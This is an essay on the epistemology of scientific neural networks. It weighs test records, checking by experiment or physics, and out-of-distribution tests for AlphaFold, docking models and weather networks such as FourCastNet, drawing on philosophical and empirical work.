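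Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability, the first of which is verification and validation. Programmers can verify that AlphaFold's training code does what they intended, but they cannot verify more than that, because AlphaFold's output is not supposed to solve any particular equations. Networks do much better on validation. AlphaFold was tested in blind contests, and GraphCast's developers tested it on weather data that they had kept out of training. Both are better validated than a simulation of the climate in 2100. Durán and Formanek themselves say that trust in climate simulations depends largely on expert knowledge, because there are too few data for thorough validation.

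The second source is robustness analysis, in which scientists compare several models to see whether a shared result comes from something the models have in common. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other represented whole populations connected by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5% to 10% more of the population infected. The modellers could trace this difference to the second simulation's omission of the detailed structure of people's contacts. Agreement between neural networks is harder to interpret because they have often been trained on the same data and may share its gaps, and because nobody can identify the part of each network that produces the shared answer.

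The third is a history of successful and unsuccessful uses. Numerical techniques for solving equations have been used for decades, and each failure taught people something about their limits. AlphaFold's history is short but unusually well documented. However, Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one.

The last source is expert knowledge. Experts choose or approve a simulation's assumptions and know roughly what range its results should fall in. A biologist can also judge whether a structure predicted by deep learning looks reasonable, but can't approve the model's assumptions, because nobody can state them. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that a history of use and the trust of experts are good evidence only in a field with settled standards for using the method, and that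 machine learning often disrupts those standards. They suggest that the theory may presuppose some of what it is meant to provide.

A neural network therefore has strong validation but only parts of the other three. Anyone who applies computational reliabilism to networks must rely much more on the test record than the theory originally did for simulations.

### Instruments or experts?

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a test record alone is not enough to justify trust in a network's predictions. The record of deep learning as a whole is no guide, partly because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train a good network. The record of a particular network has two weaknesses. First, training can produce many networks that score equally well on a test but behave very differently in use, and the score cannot be used to tell them apart. Second,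 in many fields, strange cases are fairly common even though each kind is rare, so a large test can include plenty of them and still miss most of the kinds that will turn up later.

Scientists trust instruments and experts without checking them each time, and Duede asks whether neural networks belong in either category. Some instruments work through a physical process. Seventeenth-century astronomers could trust their telescopes without understanding how the lenses magnified, because light from a planet caused the image. No such physical process connects a protein to AlphaFold's output, which is a mathematical function of whatever data someone enters.

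Other instruments carry out a procedure based on theory. Duede puts simulation in this group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* lists the idea that simulations are instruments as one of the more recent views of simulation. According to Duede, trust in a simulation is justified because people know the principles behind its procedure and when those principles apply. Given enough time, a person could carry out the procedure by hand. People also know the arithmetic a neural network performs, but not what principles, if any, it applies.

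Trust in experts depends on reasons that someone has checked. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, without reading the proof, only because someone competent has checked it. Nobody can check a network's reasons in this way, if it has any. Some techniques estimate which parts of an input most affected the output, but Duede notes that they only indicate how the network responds to inputs close to that one, and that people still have to guess what it is responding to.

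Duede nevertheless accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on networks. The justification must then be of a new kind, and Duede thinks it may come from studying the networks themselves by observation and experiment.

The telescope may be closer to a neural network than Duede allows. Duede accepts that people can learn the limits of a physical instrument through careful tests, without any theory of how it works. Those tests are still necessary even though the instrument is physically connected to what it measures. A mercury thermometer could work perfectly in Rome for a century and still fail in a Siberian winter, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. Readings in Rome would never reveal this. Whether a thermometer or a network can be trusted depends on whether the tests covered the conditions of use. The thermometer is easier to test mainly because temperature is the obvious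 condition to vary, whereas a network might be sensitive to any of thousands of features.

### Three claims about AlphaFold

Zakharova presents the problem as three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
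3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, which means that no human knows it and no human has any way of getting at it.

By the second claim, AlphaFold's unconfirmed predictions are knowledge only if they follow from some known principle of protein folding. The only candidate is whatever principle the network has learned, which no human can access. By the third claim, that principle is therefore not scientific knowledge, so the predictions aren't either.

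Someone who thinks reliability must rest on known mechanisms would give up the first claim. Someone who thinks a record is enough could most simply give up the second, arguing that scientists know how often AlphaFold is right and need nothing more. Zakharova rejects this by comparing it to a lottery. If one ticket in a million wins, a ticket holder who expects to lose will be right 99.9999% of the time, a better record than AlphaFold's. Yet the holder does not know that this ticket will lose. If such good odds are not enough for knowledge, AlphaFold's success rate cannot be enough either.

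Zakharova therefore keeps the second claim and gives up the third. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because the prediction follows from a theory. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's predictions likewise follow from a folding principle that the network has learned implicitly, and not just from a success rate. No individual knows this principle, but Zakharova argues that science as a whole can, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to a community and need not be in anyone's head. Bird requires that the results can be stated, that the community can filter out false ones, and that people can use them in further work. Zakharova thinks AlphaFold meets all three conditions, since researchers test it, publish on its accuracy and build on its structures.

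This only answers the lottery objection if AlphaFold has learned a general principle, which Zakharova assumes for the sake of the argument. The main evidence for that is AlphaFold's accuracy on new proteins, which may have other explanations. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, cite biologists who attribute its success to the nearly complete library of known shapes for single protein domains, which leaves few outliers. They also cite the example of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold correctly predicts the fold of a single haemoglobin chain without including heme, the iron-containing molecule that the chain needs to take that fold in nature. This suggests that AlphaFold learned what folded proteins look like rather than how they fold.

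The lottery objection can also be answered without a hidden principle. The ticket holder's belief depends only on the odds, so they would expect to lose even with the winning ticket. AlphaFold's output depends on the protein, and if it would have predicted a different structure for a protein with a different shape, then its prediction is connected to the facts in a way that the ticket holder's belief is not. A biologist also may not need knowledge in the philosopher's sense, because a good estimate of the odds is often enough to decide whether to spend six months on an experiment. But both answers depend on AlphaFold working on proteins like the one in question, and it is not obvious which proteins count as similar.

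### Reliable for which cases?

A method is reliable only for some class of cases, and its test record applies only to that class. This is the main objection to the view that a record of success is enough.

Suppose a network gets all 300 test cases right. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 4.9% when $p$ is 1% and lower when $p$ is higher. Its developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%.

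Suppose there are two kinds of case, and the developers drew their tests at random from a population in which one kind was very rare. A new user has many more cases of the rare kind.

| | Share of tested population | Share of new user's cases | Failure rates that fit the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common kind | 99.9% | 70% | Up to about 1% |
| Rare kind | 0.1% | 30% | Anything up to 100% |

If $a$ is the failure rate on the common kind and $b$ the rate on the rare kind, the overall rates are

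$$R_{\text{tested}} = 0.999a + 0.001b, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = 0.7a + 0.3b$$

The 300 tests limit both $R_{\text{tested}}$ and $a$ to about 0.01. They do not limit $b$, because failing on every rare case would add only 0.001 to $R_{\text{tested}}$. The chance that 300 tests include no rare cases is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%, so a network that fails on every rare case and no others would have the same chance of a perfect score. The new user's failure rate could be as high as 31%.

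As Grote and colleagues explain, a test score is also a fair guide only if nobody used the test cases to choose the network, since the score would otherwise overstate the network's accuracy. CASP's blind design meets this requirement, but no test design can ensure that later cases will resemble the test cases. When the virus that causes Covid-19 mutated, for example, some early symptoms became less useful for predicting infection. A good record may itself lead people to try a method on new kinds of case, and someone who has come to trust AlphaFold on natural proteins may well try it on artificial ones.

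To look up the record for the right class, the new user has to choose among the many classes that every case belongs to. A protein might come from a bacterium, sit in a cell membrane, bind zinc and have 200 known relatives, and AlphaFold's accuracy could be different for each of these groups. A broad class such as "all proteins" contains many tests, but most of them may be irrelevant to this protein. The class of bacterial membrane proteins that bind zinc and have about 200 relatives is more relevant, but it may contain no tests. The record does not show which class to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

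Buijsman and Durán concede that computational reliabilism, which Durán co-developed, gives no method for determining the range of cases in which a model is reliable. Their example is a learned cloud scheme that might be reliable only for temperature changes below 4 K. People who apply the theory have to work out such limits for each model.

### Claiming less

A reliabilist can reply with a narrower claim. Grote and colleagues describe Buijsman's proposal that a process only has to be reliable in a range of circumstances around the actual case. Some measure of similarity sets the range, which has to be wide enough that a right answer would not be an accident. On this account, someone can be justified in trusting AlphaFold's prediction for an ordinary bacterial enzyme without knowing how well it performs on artificial proteins.

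This also suggests testing the rare kind of case directly in the example with two kinds. If the network gets 29 rare cases right without a failure, its failure rate on them is below 10% with 95% confidence, and 299 successes without a failure would lower that limit to 1%. These tests don't require an explanation of the network. If the tests were instead drawn at random from the original population, it would take about 299,000 of them to include 299 rare cases.

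The hard part is finding out that the rare kind exists. Sometimes a pattern in the failures reveals it, as when AlphaFold's developers found that accuracy drops for proteins with few known relatives. People can also guess which differences might matter and test those. Jumper told the Lindau audience that AlphaFold had predicted proteins with supposedly novel folds about as accurately as others. This is good evidence about one kind of novelty, but a difference that matters to a network may not look important to people. Doboszewski and Elder cite a network that could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy. It worked on galaxies from the simulation it was trained on but failed on galaxies from another simulation. The network's opacity made it hard to find out why it failed.

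People who prefer known mechanisms have a version of the same problem. Simulations of the same type reproduced the observations of the black hole in the galaxy M87 but failed for the one in our own galaxy. Before relying on a mechanism in a new case, scientists have to judge whether the simulation's assumptions still hold, based partly on past successes and failures. Knowing the mechanism does help them guess which differences will matter, as with temperature and water vapour in a warmer climate. But a reliabilist can also use this knowledge to choose which classes to test.

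The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone can get a record for the relevant class. Weather forecasting is the most favourable case. Forecasters learn within days whether they were right, so they can keep separate records for tropical storms, cold spells and ordinary rain, although they will always have few tests of record-breaking heat. Protein structure prediction is in between, because experimenters can solve a sample of structures from almost any class that worries them, but only slowly. No record exists for the climate at the end of the century, so a consistent reliabilist has to admit that success in today's climate is not enough.

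Doboszewski and Elder accept that scientists can rely on opaque methods, but they want the training data to cover a wide range of physical possibilities and scientists to keep track of biases. If those conditions are met, scientists can trust a network that does well against established results in a domain they have already explored by other means. One such network, trained on 1,488 asteroid trails that volunteers had identified, searched the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for more. It reported 2,487 new trails, and astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them (68%) on inspection. Where there are no established results to compare with, Doboszewski and Elder would trust a network's answer only if independent methods agree with it.

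## The view that predictions need checking, not explaining

If scientists are going to confirm a network's answer by an independent method, they may not need to know how the network reached it. Duede develops this idea from an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is right. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and if the experiment works, it doesn't matter whether dreams are reliable. In Duede's view, a network's opacity is a problem mainly when people treat its output as a finding. If they treat it as a lead, the evidence for their eventual claim comes from elsewhere. A good test record is then enough, because it only has to help them choose which leads to follow.

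### A theorem about knots

Duede's clearest example comes from pure mathematics. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and mathematicians describe it by its invariants, which stay the same however someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric and describe the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry and the algebra but had no precise conjecture. A team of mathematicians and machine-learning researchers found one as follows:

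1. They collected the geometric invariants and signatures of many knots and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry.
2. The network was right about 78% of the time on knots kept out of training, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably some connection to find.
3. They measured how strongly the network's error responded to a small change in each geometric invariant. Three numbers mattered most: the real and imaginary parts of a complex number $\mu$, and a number $\lambda$. Both come from the geometry of a thin tube around the knot, with $\mu$ describing a trip around the tube and $\lambda$ a trip along it.
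4. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of $\lambda/\mu$. They conjectured that it is roughly twice the signature.
5. They constructed unusual knots that broke the first version of the conjecture, revised it, and proved the revised version.

The theorem says that for some constant $c$ and every hyperbolic knot $K$ (a very large class of knots),

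$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space becomes at its narrowest.

The proof does not rely on the network, so the theorem would still be true if the 78% result had been a fluke. Duede argues that opacity did not matter in the third step either, although that step could be seen as an attempt to look inside the network. In his view, the team examined only the network's inputs, which were never hidden, and a slower search through combinations of inputs would have worked as well.

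A proof is an unusually strong check because it covers every hyperbolic knot, including knots unlike any in the training data. An experiment that confirms one predicted protein structure is little evidence that the next prediction is right. Duede gives protein folding as an example of a field where a network's opacity remains a problem because people treat its outputs as findings.

### Predicted structures as hypotheses

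Some structural biologists would rather change how people treat predictions than explain them. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) recommend that biologists use predictions to plan experiments and then confirm the details by determining the structure experimentally.

To determine a protein's structure, crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal of it and use the scattered pattern to compute a map of electron density, which is highest where the atoms are. They then build a model of the protein into this map and publish it. Most assessments of AlphaFold compare its predictions with published models, which are partly a person's interpretation of the map. Terwilliger and colleagues instead compared the predictions with maps of 102 crystals, which they computed without using the published models. The predictions had an average correlation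 of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published models, where 1 is a perfect match. The team closed part of this gap by warping the predictions to remove bending over long distances, which raised their average correlation to 0.67.

Proteins are flexible, so a prediction could differ from the structure in one crystal and still describe the protein reasonably well. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of crystals in which the same protein had packed differently.

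| Difference | AlphaFold and a crystal structure | Two crystal structures of one protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance between backbones | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Side chains in a clearly different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains incompatible with the measured density | 7% | 2% |
| Backbone positions more than 2 Å apart | 10%, counting only those with very high confidence | 5% |

Flexibility explains only part of the disagreement. The errors were no rarer in the parts of proteins that biologists care about most. Of the 733 amino acids named in the papers on these structures, 7% had predicted side chains that were incompatible with the measurements. A biologist comparing distantly related proteins, whose shapes may differ by 2 or 3 angstroms anyway, can tolerate an error of 1 angstrom, but a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket may not be able to. The sample also favoured AlphaFold, which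 had very high confidence in 86% of the sample's amino acids, compared with 36% across all human proteins.

Experimental checks of AlphaFold are not always independent of it. X-ray detectors record the brightness of each scattered ray but not its phase (the position of its wave crests), and crystallographers need both to compute a map. They often take the missing phases from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes many cases in which a predicted structure served this purpose, including some where every known structure had failed. Terwilliger and colleagues also started their maps from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. Yet in the example they show in detail, the map showed the side chains where the published model had them, even where AlphaFold had placed them elsewhere, so the measurements outweighed the prediction used to help interpret them.

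### Substituting an answer into the equations

Checking a prediction against known physics can be much faster than running an experiment. If a network's prediction is supposed to solve an equation, anyone can substitute it into the equation and measure the residual, which is the amount left over. This usually takes far less computation than solving the equation and requires no knowledge of the network.

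A small residual does not always mean a small error, however. Take the equations

$$x = b_1, \qquad 0.01\,y = b_2$$

with $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0.01$, so that the right answer is $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. Suppose two networks each get one of the unknowns wrong:

| Prediction | Residual | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 1,\; y = 1.1$ | 0.001 in the second equation | 0.1 in $y$ |
| $x = 1.05,\; y = 1$ | 0.05 in the first equation | 0.05 in $x$ |

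Someone comparing residuals would think the prediction with $y = 1.1$ was fifty times better, although its error is twice as large. The coefficient 0.01 shrinks any error in $y$ a hundredfold before it reaches the residual. With only two equations it is easy to undo this by dividing 0.001 by 0.01. For a large system of linear equations $Au = b$, a predicted solution with residual $r$ has an error $e$ that satisfies $Ae = r$, so

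$$\|e\| \le \|A^{-1}\|\,\|r\|$$

where the bars denote the size of a vector or matrix. Here $\|A^{-1}\|$ is 100, so a residual of 0.001 guarantees only that the error is no more than 0.1. A residual is therefore informative when someone can also estimate how far the equations might magnify it. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, the magnification grows with the length of the forecast.

Like verification, a residual check also cannot reveal that the equations or the inputs are wrong.

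### Physical tests for molecules

There is no equation that a biologist can cheaply use to check a whole predicted protein structure in this way. But chemistry rules out many arrangements of atoms, and a program can look for those. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, published a set of such tests for docking, the task of predicting how a small molecule such as a drug sits in a protein. The small molecule is called the ligand and its predicted position is called a pose. The main tests are:

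| Property | What a pose needs to pass |
|---|---|
| Bond lengths and angles | No more than 25% outside the range expected for that molecule |
| Flatness | Every atom of an aromatic ring within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Clashes | No ligand atom closer to a protein atom than 75% of their combined radii |
| Chirality | The same left-handed or right-handed arrangements of atoms as the real molecule |
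| Strain | An energy at most 100 times the average for 50 computed shapes of the molecule |

Chirality matters because a molecule and its mirror image can have very different effects in the body. The thresholds are loose enough that nearly all the experimental structures in the two test sets pass.

Buttenschoen and colleagues applied the tests to five deep-learning programs and two conventional ones, Gold and AutoDock Vina. On 85 well-known cases, most of which were in the networks' training data, the network DiffDock placed 72% of ligands within 2 angstroms of the right position, and Gold placed 67%. When the team counted only poses that also passed every test, DiffDock dropped to 47% and Gold to 64%. Another network, TankBind, dropped from 59% to 6%, and it often got the chirality wrong. On 308 newer cases, Gold and Vina produced accurate and valid poses 55% and 58% of the time, while DiffDock,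 the best of the networks, did so 12% of the time.

The team then used a force field, a set of formulas for the forces between atoms, to adjust each ligand inside its protein. This repaired many of the networks' poses, but the networks still did not outperform the conventional programs. The result supports the view that predictions need checking, not explaining, since the team could use physics to find faults and fix some of them without knowing why the networks had made them.

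Newer programs do much better. *SIGMADOCK* (Prat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built ligands from rigid pieces that already had the right geometry, and got accurate and valid poses in 79.9% of the newer cases. It was the first deep-learning program to beat conventional docking on that test with comparable training data. *Pearl* (2025) reports 84.7% for a co-folding model, counting a case as a success if any of five predictions was good enough. Requiring validity lowered its score by only 0.4%. Software has also made the validity tests routine. The docking program *EasyDock 1.3* can run them on every pose and keep only those that pass, without needing an experimental structure.

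Larger complexes are still difficult. Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* that AlphaFold 3 produced no physically valid structures in five attempts for 26% of the targets from a 2022 CASP round. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 start from random atom positions and refine them in about 200 steps. When Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues pushed overlapping atoms apart and corrected the ligand's geometry during the last 40 steps, two other co-folding models produced valid structures for every target in five test sets.

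### Physically possible but wrong

The same work also shows the limit of these tests, because making every structure valid left accuracy about the same. *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that guarantees validity but is only about as accurate as its competitors. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues point out that a program can test validity while making a prediction, but measuring accuracy requires a structure determined by experiment.

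Guaranteeing validity can even make a validity test useless as a sign of accuracy. Suppose half of a network's poses are right, and 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones pass the test. A pose that passes then has a 75% chance of being right. If the developers change the program so that every pose passes, without making it more accurate, that chance falls back to 50%, the same as without the test. The poses are still more useful than before, because chemists can work with them directly.

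The AlphaFold comparison shows that good geometry can mislead. Only 0.2% of the side chains in the predictions had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the published models, but the published models fitted the measurements far better.

*Integrating Machine Learning-Based Pose Sampling with Established Scoring Functions for Virtual Screening* found that docking programs produced valid poses far more often than poses that agreed with experiment. A later version of DiffDock produced at least one valid pose for 99.5% of 2,785 active compounds, but only 21.9% of the compounds had a valid pose that closely reproduced a pattern of contacts seen in an experimental structure of the same protein. Some of the rest may be right, since a new compound can bind in a new way. Vina had a similar gap, with 99.5% and 29.8%, so the problem is not specific to neural networks.

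The tests can also reject accurate predictions. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) describes accurate poses that failed because the tests counted the ligand's binding to a metal ion as a clash.

### Does physics add to a network's confidence?

Physics can also help rank predictions, and protein design provides a large test of this. A binder is a protein designed to attach to a chosen target, often to block it. Designers generate thousands of candidates by computer, use a structure-prediction network to model each one attached to the target, and send the most promising to a laboratory. They usually choose these by the network's confidence score for the modelled complex.

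Overath and colleagues, in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, collected 3,766 designed binders that laboratories had tested against 15 targets, and calculated more than 200 features of each. They judged each feature by average precision, which is high when ranking by that feature puts the designs that bind near the top. The best confidence score, from AlphaFold 3, had 1.4 times the average precision of a commonly used one. Adding physical measures, such as the estimated binding energy and how well the two surfaces fit together, improved the predictions further. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, cite this as evidence that physics still contributes something the confidence scores miss. They also note that many high-confidence designs failed in the laboratory.

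It isn't clear that this advantage will last. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, tested newer networks on 3,532 designs from the same collection. Their combined confidence reached an average precision of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold 3. The comparison did not include physical measures. Those measures might improve on the newer networks too, or the networks might already capture the same information. Physical scores also have gaps. Lu and Huang list water molecules, acidity and competition from other proteins among what design methods often leave out.

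Anthropic's Claude models then ran design projects with no human input into the designs, using the newer networks to select them. Of the 1,320 designs that gave usable laboratory results, 354 bound their targets. Almost three quarters failed despite passing the computer checks, but this is still a very good result because only some of the designs needed to work. In another project, reported in *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, 707 of 12,000 designs, or about 6%, worked in immune cells. At that rate, testing pays for itself if a working design is worth more than about 17 times the cost of a test. The case for checking is most convincing in protein design, because a method can be wrong most of the time and still be useful.

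However, a laboratory check confirms only what it measures. Shanehsazzadeh's tests showed that the proteins bind, but nobody determined any of their structures, so they may not bind in the way the networks predicted.

### When nobody checks, or nobody can

Scientists can check only the leads they follow. If a network ranks a million molecules and a company tests the best thousand, the tests will expose the false hits but not the good drugs that the network ranked too low. An unreliable network can therefore cause scientists to miss a discovery without anyone noticing, even if every published claim is backed by solid evidence.

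Checking each prediction also becomes impractical as the number grows. As Zakharova observed, most scientists build on AlphaFold's structures without confirming them first, and so do other networks. *Predicting protein protein interactions in the human proteome* (2025) describes a network trained on pairs of protein parts taken from 200 million predicted structures. Its developers used it to screen 200 million pairs of human proteins and reported 17,849 likely interactions, offering the modelled complexes as hypotheses. They expect 90% of the interactions to be real, which leaves about 1,785 that are not. Earlier experimental screens had missed 3,631 of the interactions, and these are the ones a biologist would find most interesting. If all the errors were among them, nearly half of these new interactions would be false, even though 90% of the full set would still be real.

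A biologist could still test any one of those interactions before relying on it, but a city has to decide whether to evacuate before the rain can be measured. Forecasters can compare a network's forecast with one from a physics-based model. If the network predicts 40 millimetres of rain and the physics-based model predicts 150, though, they have only the two models' records on earlier storms to help them decide which to believe, and those storms may have been milder than this one.

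## Does accuracy on tests carry over to unfamiliar cases?

A forecaster choosing between 40 and 150 millimetres of rain would like to know how the network behaves in storms stronger than any in its training data. Researchers can learn something about this by removing the strong storms from the training data, retraining the network, and running it on the storms they removed. Biologists have done the same kind of test by leaving out types of protein.

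People who hold the three views expect different things from these experiments. Those who think reliability must rest on known mechanisms expect accuracy to collapse on unfamiliar cases. Those who rely on a record of success can accept either result, but they need to know which records apply to which cases. For those who check every prediction anyway, lower accuracy mostly means more wasted experiments.

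### How a test can leak

The simplest test is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This works when the cases are independent, which scientific data rarely are. Suppose a database consists of protein families with five near-identical members each, and a random fifth of all the proteins goes into the test set. A test protein has no close relative in the training data only if the other four members of its family are also in the test set. The chance of that is about $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. A program that looked up the most similar known protein and copied its structure would do very well on this test but would be useless on a new family.

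This kind of overlap, called data leakage, makes a test easier than it looks. Training and testing on weather records from nearby times would also cause leakage, because the atmosphere at noon is much like it was at six in the morning. Lam and colleagues avoided this by testing GraphCast on a later year than any in its training data.

Leakage can be harder to spot in data on how strongly molecules bind to proteins. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) describes tests that took binding molecules from one database and non-binding molecules from another, so a network could score well by learning to tell the databases apart. It also describes overlap between PDBbind, the usual training set of about 19,000 complexes, and CASF-2016, a standard test set of 285. The developers of a fairly simple network called GEMS removed the closest matches from the training data, and GEMS then outperformed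 larger networks. Some of the larger networks' apparent progress may therefore have come from memorising.

There are three common alternatives to a random split:

| How to choose the test cases | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| By date: test only on cases published after the training data | The method works on what people studied next | Many new cases may be near-copies of old ones |
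| By similarity: sort the test cases by their distance from the training data | How accuracy changes as cases become less familiar | Whether this kind of similarity matters to the network |
| By category: remove a whole category, then retrain | The network can do without examples of that category | How it does on categories nobody thought to remove |

Less familiar cases may also be harder. One way to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity is to test the same cases with a method that learned much less from the data. In the docking tests by Buttenschoen and colleagues, the conventional program Gold did 9 percentage points worse on the newer complexes than on the well-known ones, and the network DiffDock did 35 points worse. Gold's drop roughly indicates how much harder the newer complexes were, so something else, probably unfamiliarity, explains most of DiffDock's drop.

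### Removing fold types

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2, including the training code that DeepMind had not released. A full training run took about 50,000 hours of processor time, but the network reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of that time. The team could therefore retrain it many times on reduced data, stopping each run early. They scored each predicted structure from 0 to 1 by how well the distances between nearby amino acids matched those in the experimental structure.

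The OpenFold team first cut the number of training examples at random. A network trained on 10,000 protein chains scored just over 0.81, while one trained on the full set of about 132,000 peaked at 0.83 in the same early phase of training. Nielsen describes the 10,000-chain network as comparable to the full OpenFold, but OpenFold reached 0.90 once fully trained. With only 1,000 chains, the score was 0.64. The first AlphaFold had a median of 0.62 when it won the 2018 CASP contest, though on different and probably harder proteins.

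Cutting the training data at random leaves most kinds of protein in it. To remove whole kinds, the team used CATH, a standard catalogue that sorts protein domains into 1,385 fold types, 42 broader architectures and four classes. They set aside 100 fold types for testing and trained networks on smaller and smaller shares of the rest. The smallest share, 5% of the remaining fold types, contained about 2,000 chains. The network trained on it still scored close to 0.6 on fold types absent from its training data.

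Ahdritz and colleagues also ran all the retrained networks on one common set of recently solved proteins, which they had not filtered by fold type:

| Share of categories kept | Score when removing fold types | Score when removing architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Removing half the fold types from the training data lowered accuracy by only 0.02. But variety clearly mattered, because a network trained on 6,400 chains from 10% of the fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random.

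In the most drastic version, the team trained one network almost entirely on proteins made of helices and another almost entirely on proteins made of flat sheets. Both scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain helices and sheets together. On a protein made nearly all of sheets, the helix-trained network predicted poorly formed sheets and a small helix that should not be there, but the overall shape was not wildly wrong.

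These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AlphaFold 2 looks up whole folds from memory, but the withheld fold types were less unfamiliar to the network than they would look to a biologist. The team blocked two ways information about them could have leaked back in. They gave the network no known structures of similar proteins, and they left out a usual training stage that uses AlphaFold's own predictions, because the AlphaFold that made those predictions had been trained on every fold type. However, they kept the alignments of related sequences, which hold clues to a protein's shape even when its fold is new. Ahdritz and colleagues also conclude that the network learns mostly from local patterns, such as short fragments and single helices, and a new fold can be made of familiar pieces. A natural-looking protein with hardly any known relatives may therefore be a harder case.

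Some proteins take more than one shape. In another retraining experiment, Bryant and Noé retrained the AlphaFold 2 architecture with the alternative shapes left out. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that the network predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly. The successes were small or moderate rearrangements, such as one domain turning relative to another. The network consistently failed on proteins that switch part of their structure to a different fold. The two experiments used the same architecture but give quite different impressions of how well it handles unfamiliar cases.

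### Removing strong cyclones

For weather, the most carefully controlled experiment is by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The team used FourCastNet, one of the earlier weather networks and one of the cheaper ones to train, with data from 1979 to 2015. They made five training sets:

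1. The full data.
2. The data without any global weather state in which pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data.
3. A control set of the same reduced size, from which they had removed only states without strong cyclones.
4. The data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific.
5. The data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

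They also removed the two states before each strong cyclone, because part of the training used the next two time steps as target outputs, which would otherwise have included the storm. They trained five copies of the network on each training set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which in this dataset means a central pressure below 970 hectopascals.

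The main example is Hurricane Lee in 2023. The team ran five copies of each network from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts for each training set. In nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on the full set or the control set, Lee's central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and none got below 980 hectopascals in five days. Results for the other 19 storms were similar. When the networks trained without strong cyclones were started with a cyclone already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken towards the range they had been trained on.

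The control set rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. Standard test scores would have given no reason to prefer one network to another, because the networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on average global weather, on weaker cyclones, and even on the tracks of the strongest cyclones. The failing forecasts also gave no sign that anything was wrong.

The networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better. They forecast intensification for all the test storms in that ocean, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the network trained without strong western Pacific cyclones matched the one trained on all the data. In a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh called this kind of transfer encouraging and unexpected. The network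 could have learned a separate rule for each ocean, because location is implicit in its inputs.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained plenty of middle-latitude storms with equally low pressure, but these did not help with this transfer. Falling pressure is closely tied to rising wind in a tropical cyclone, but much less so in a middle-latitude storm, which gets its energy from contrasts between warm and cold air.

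FourCastNet is only one, older network. Sun and colleagues expect the result to hold for newer networks because they learn similarly, but repeating the experiment on them would be expensive. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer probabilistic networks on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational networks had a larger advantage over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is good news for forecasters, but nobody had withheld any storms from the networks' training data, so the test doesn't show whether they could forecast strong storms without having trained on any.

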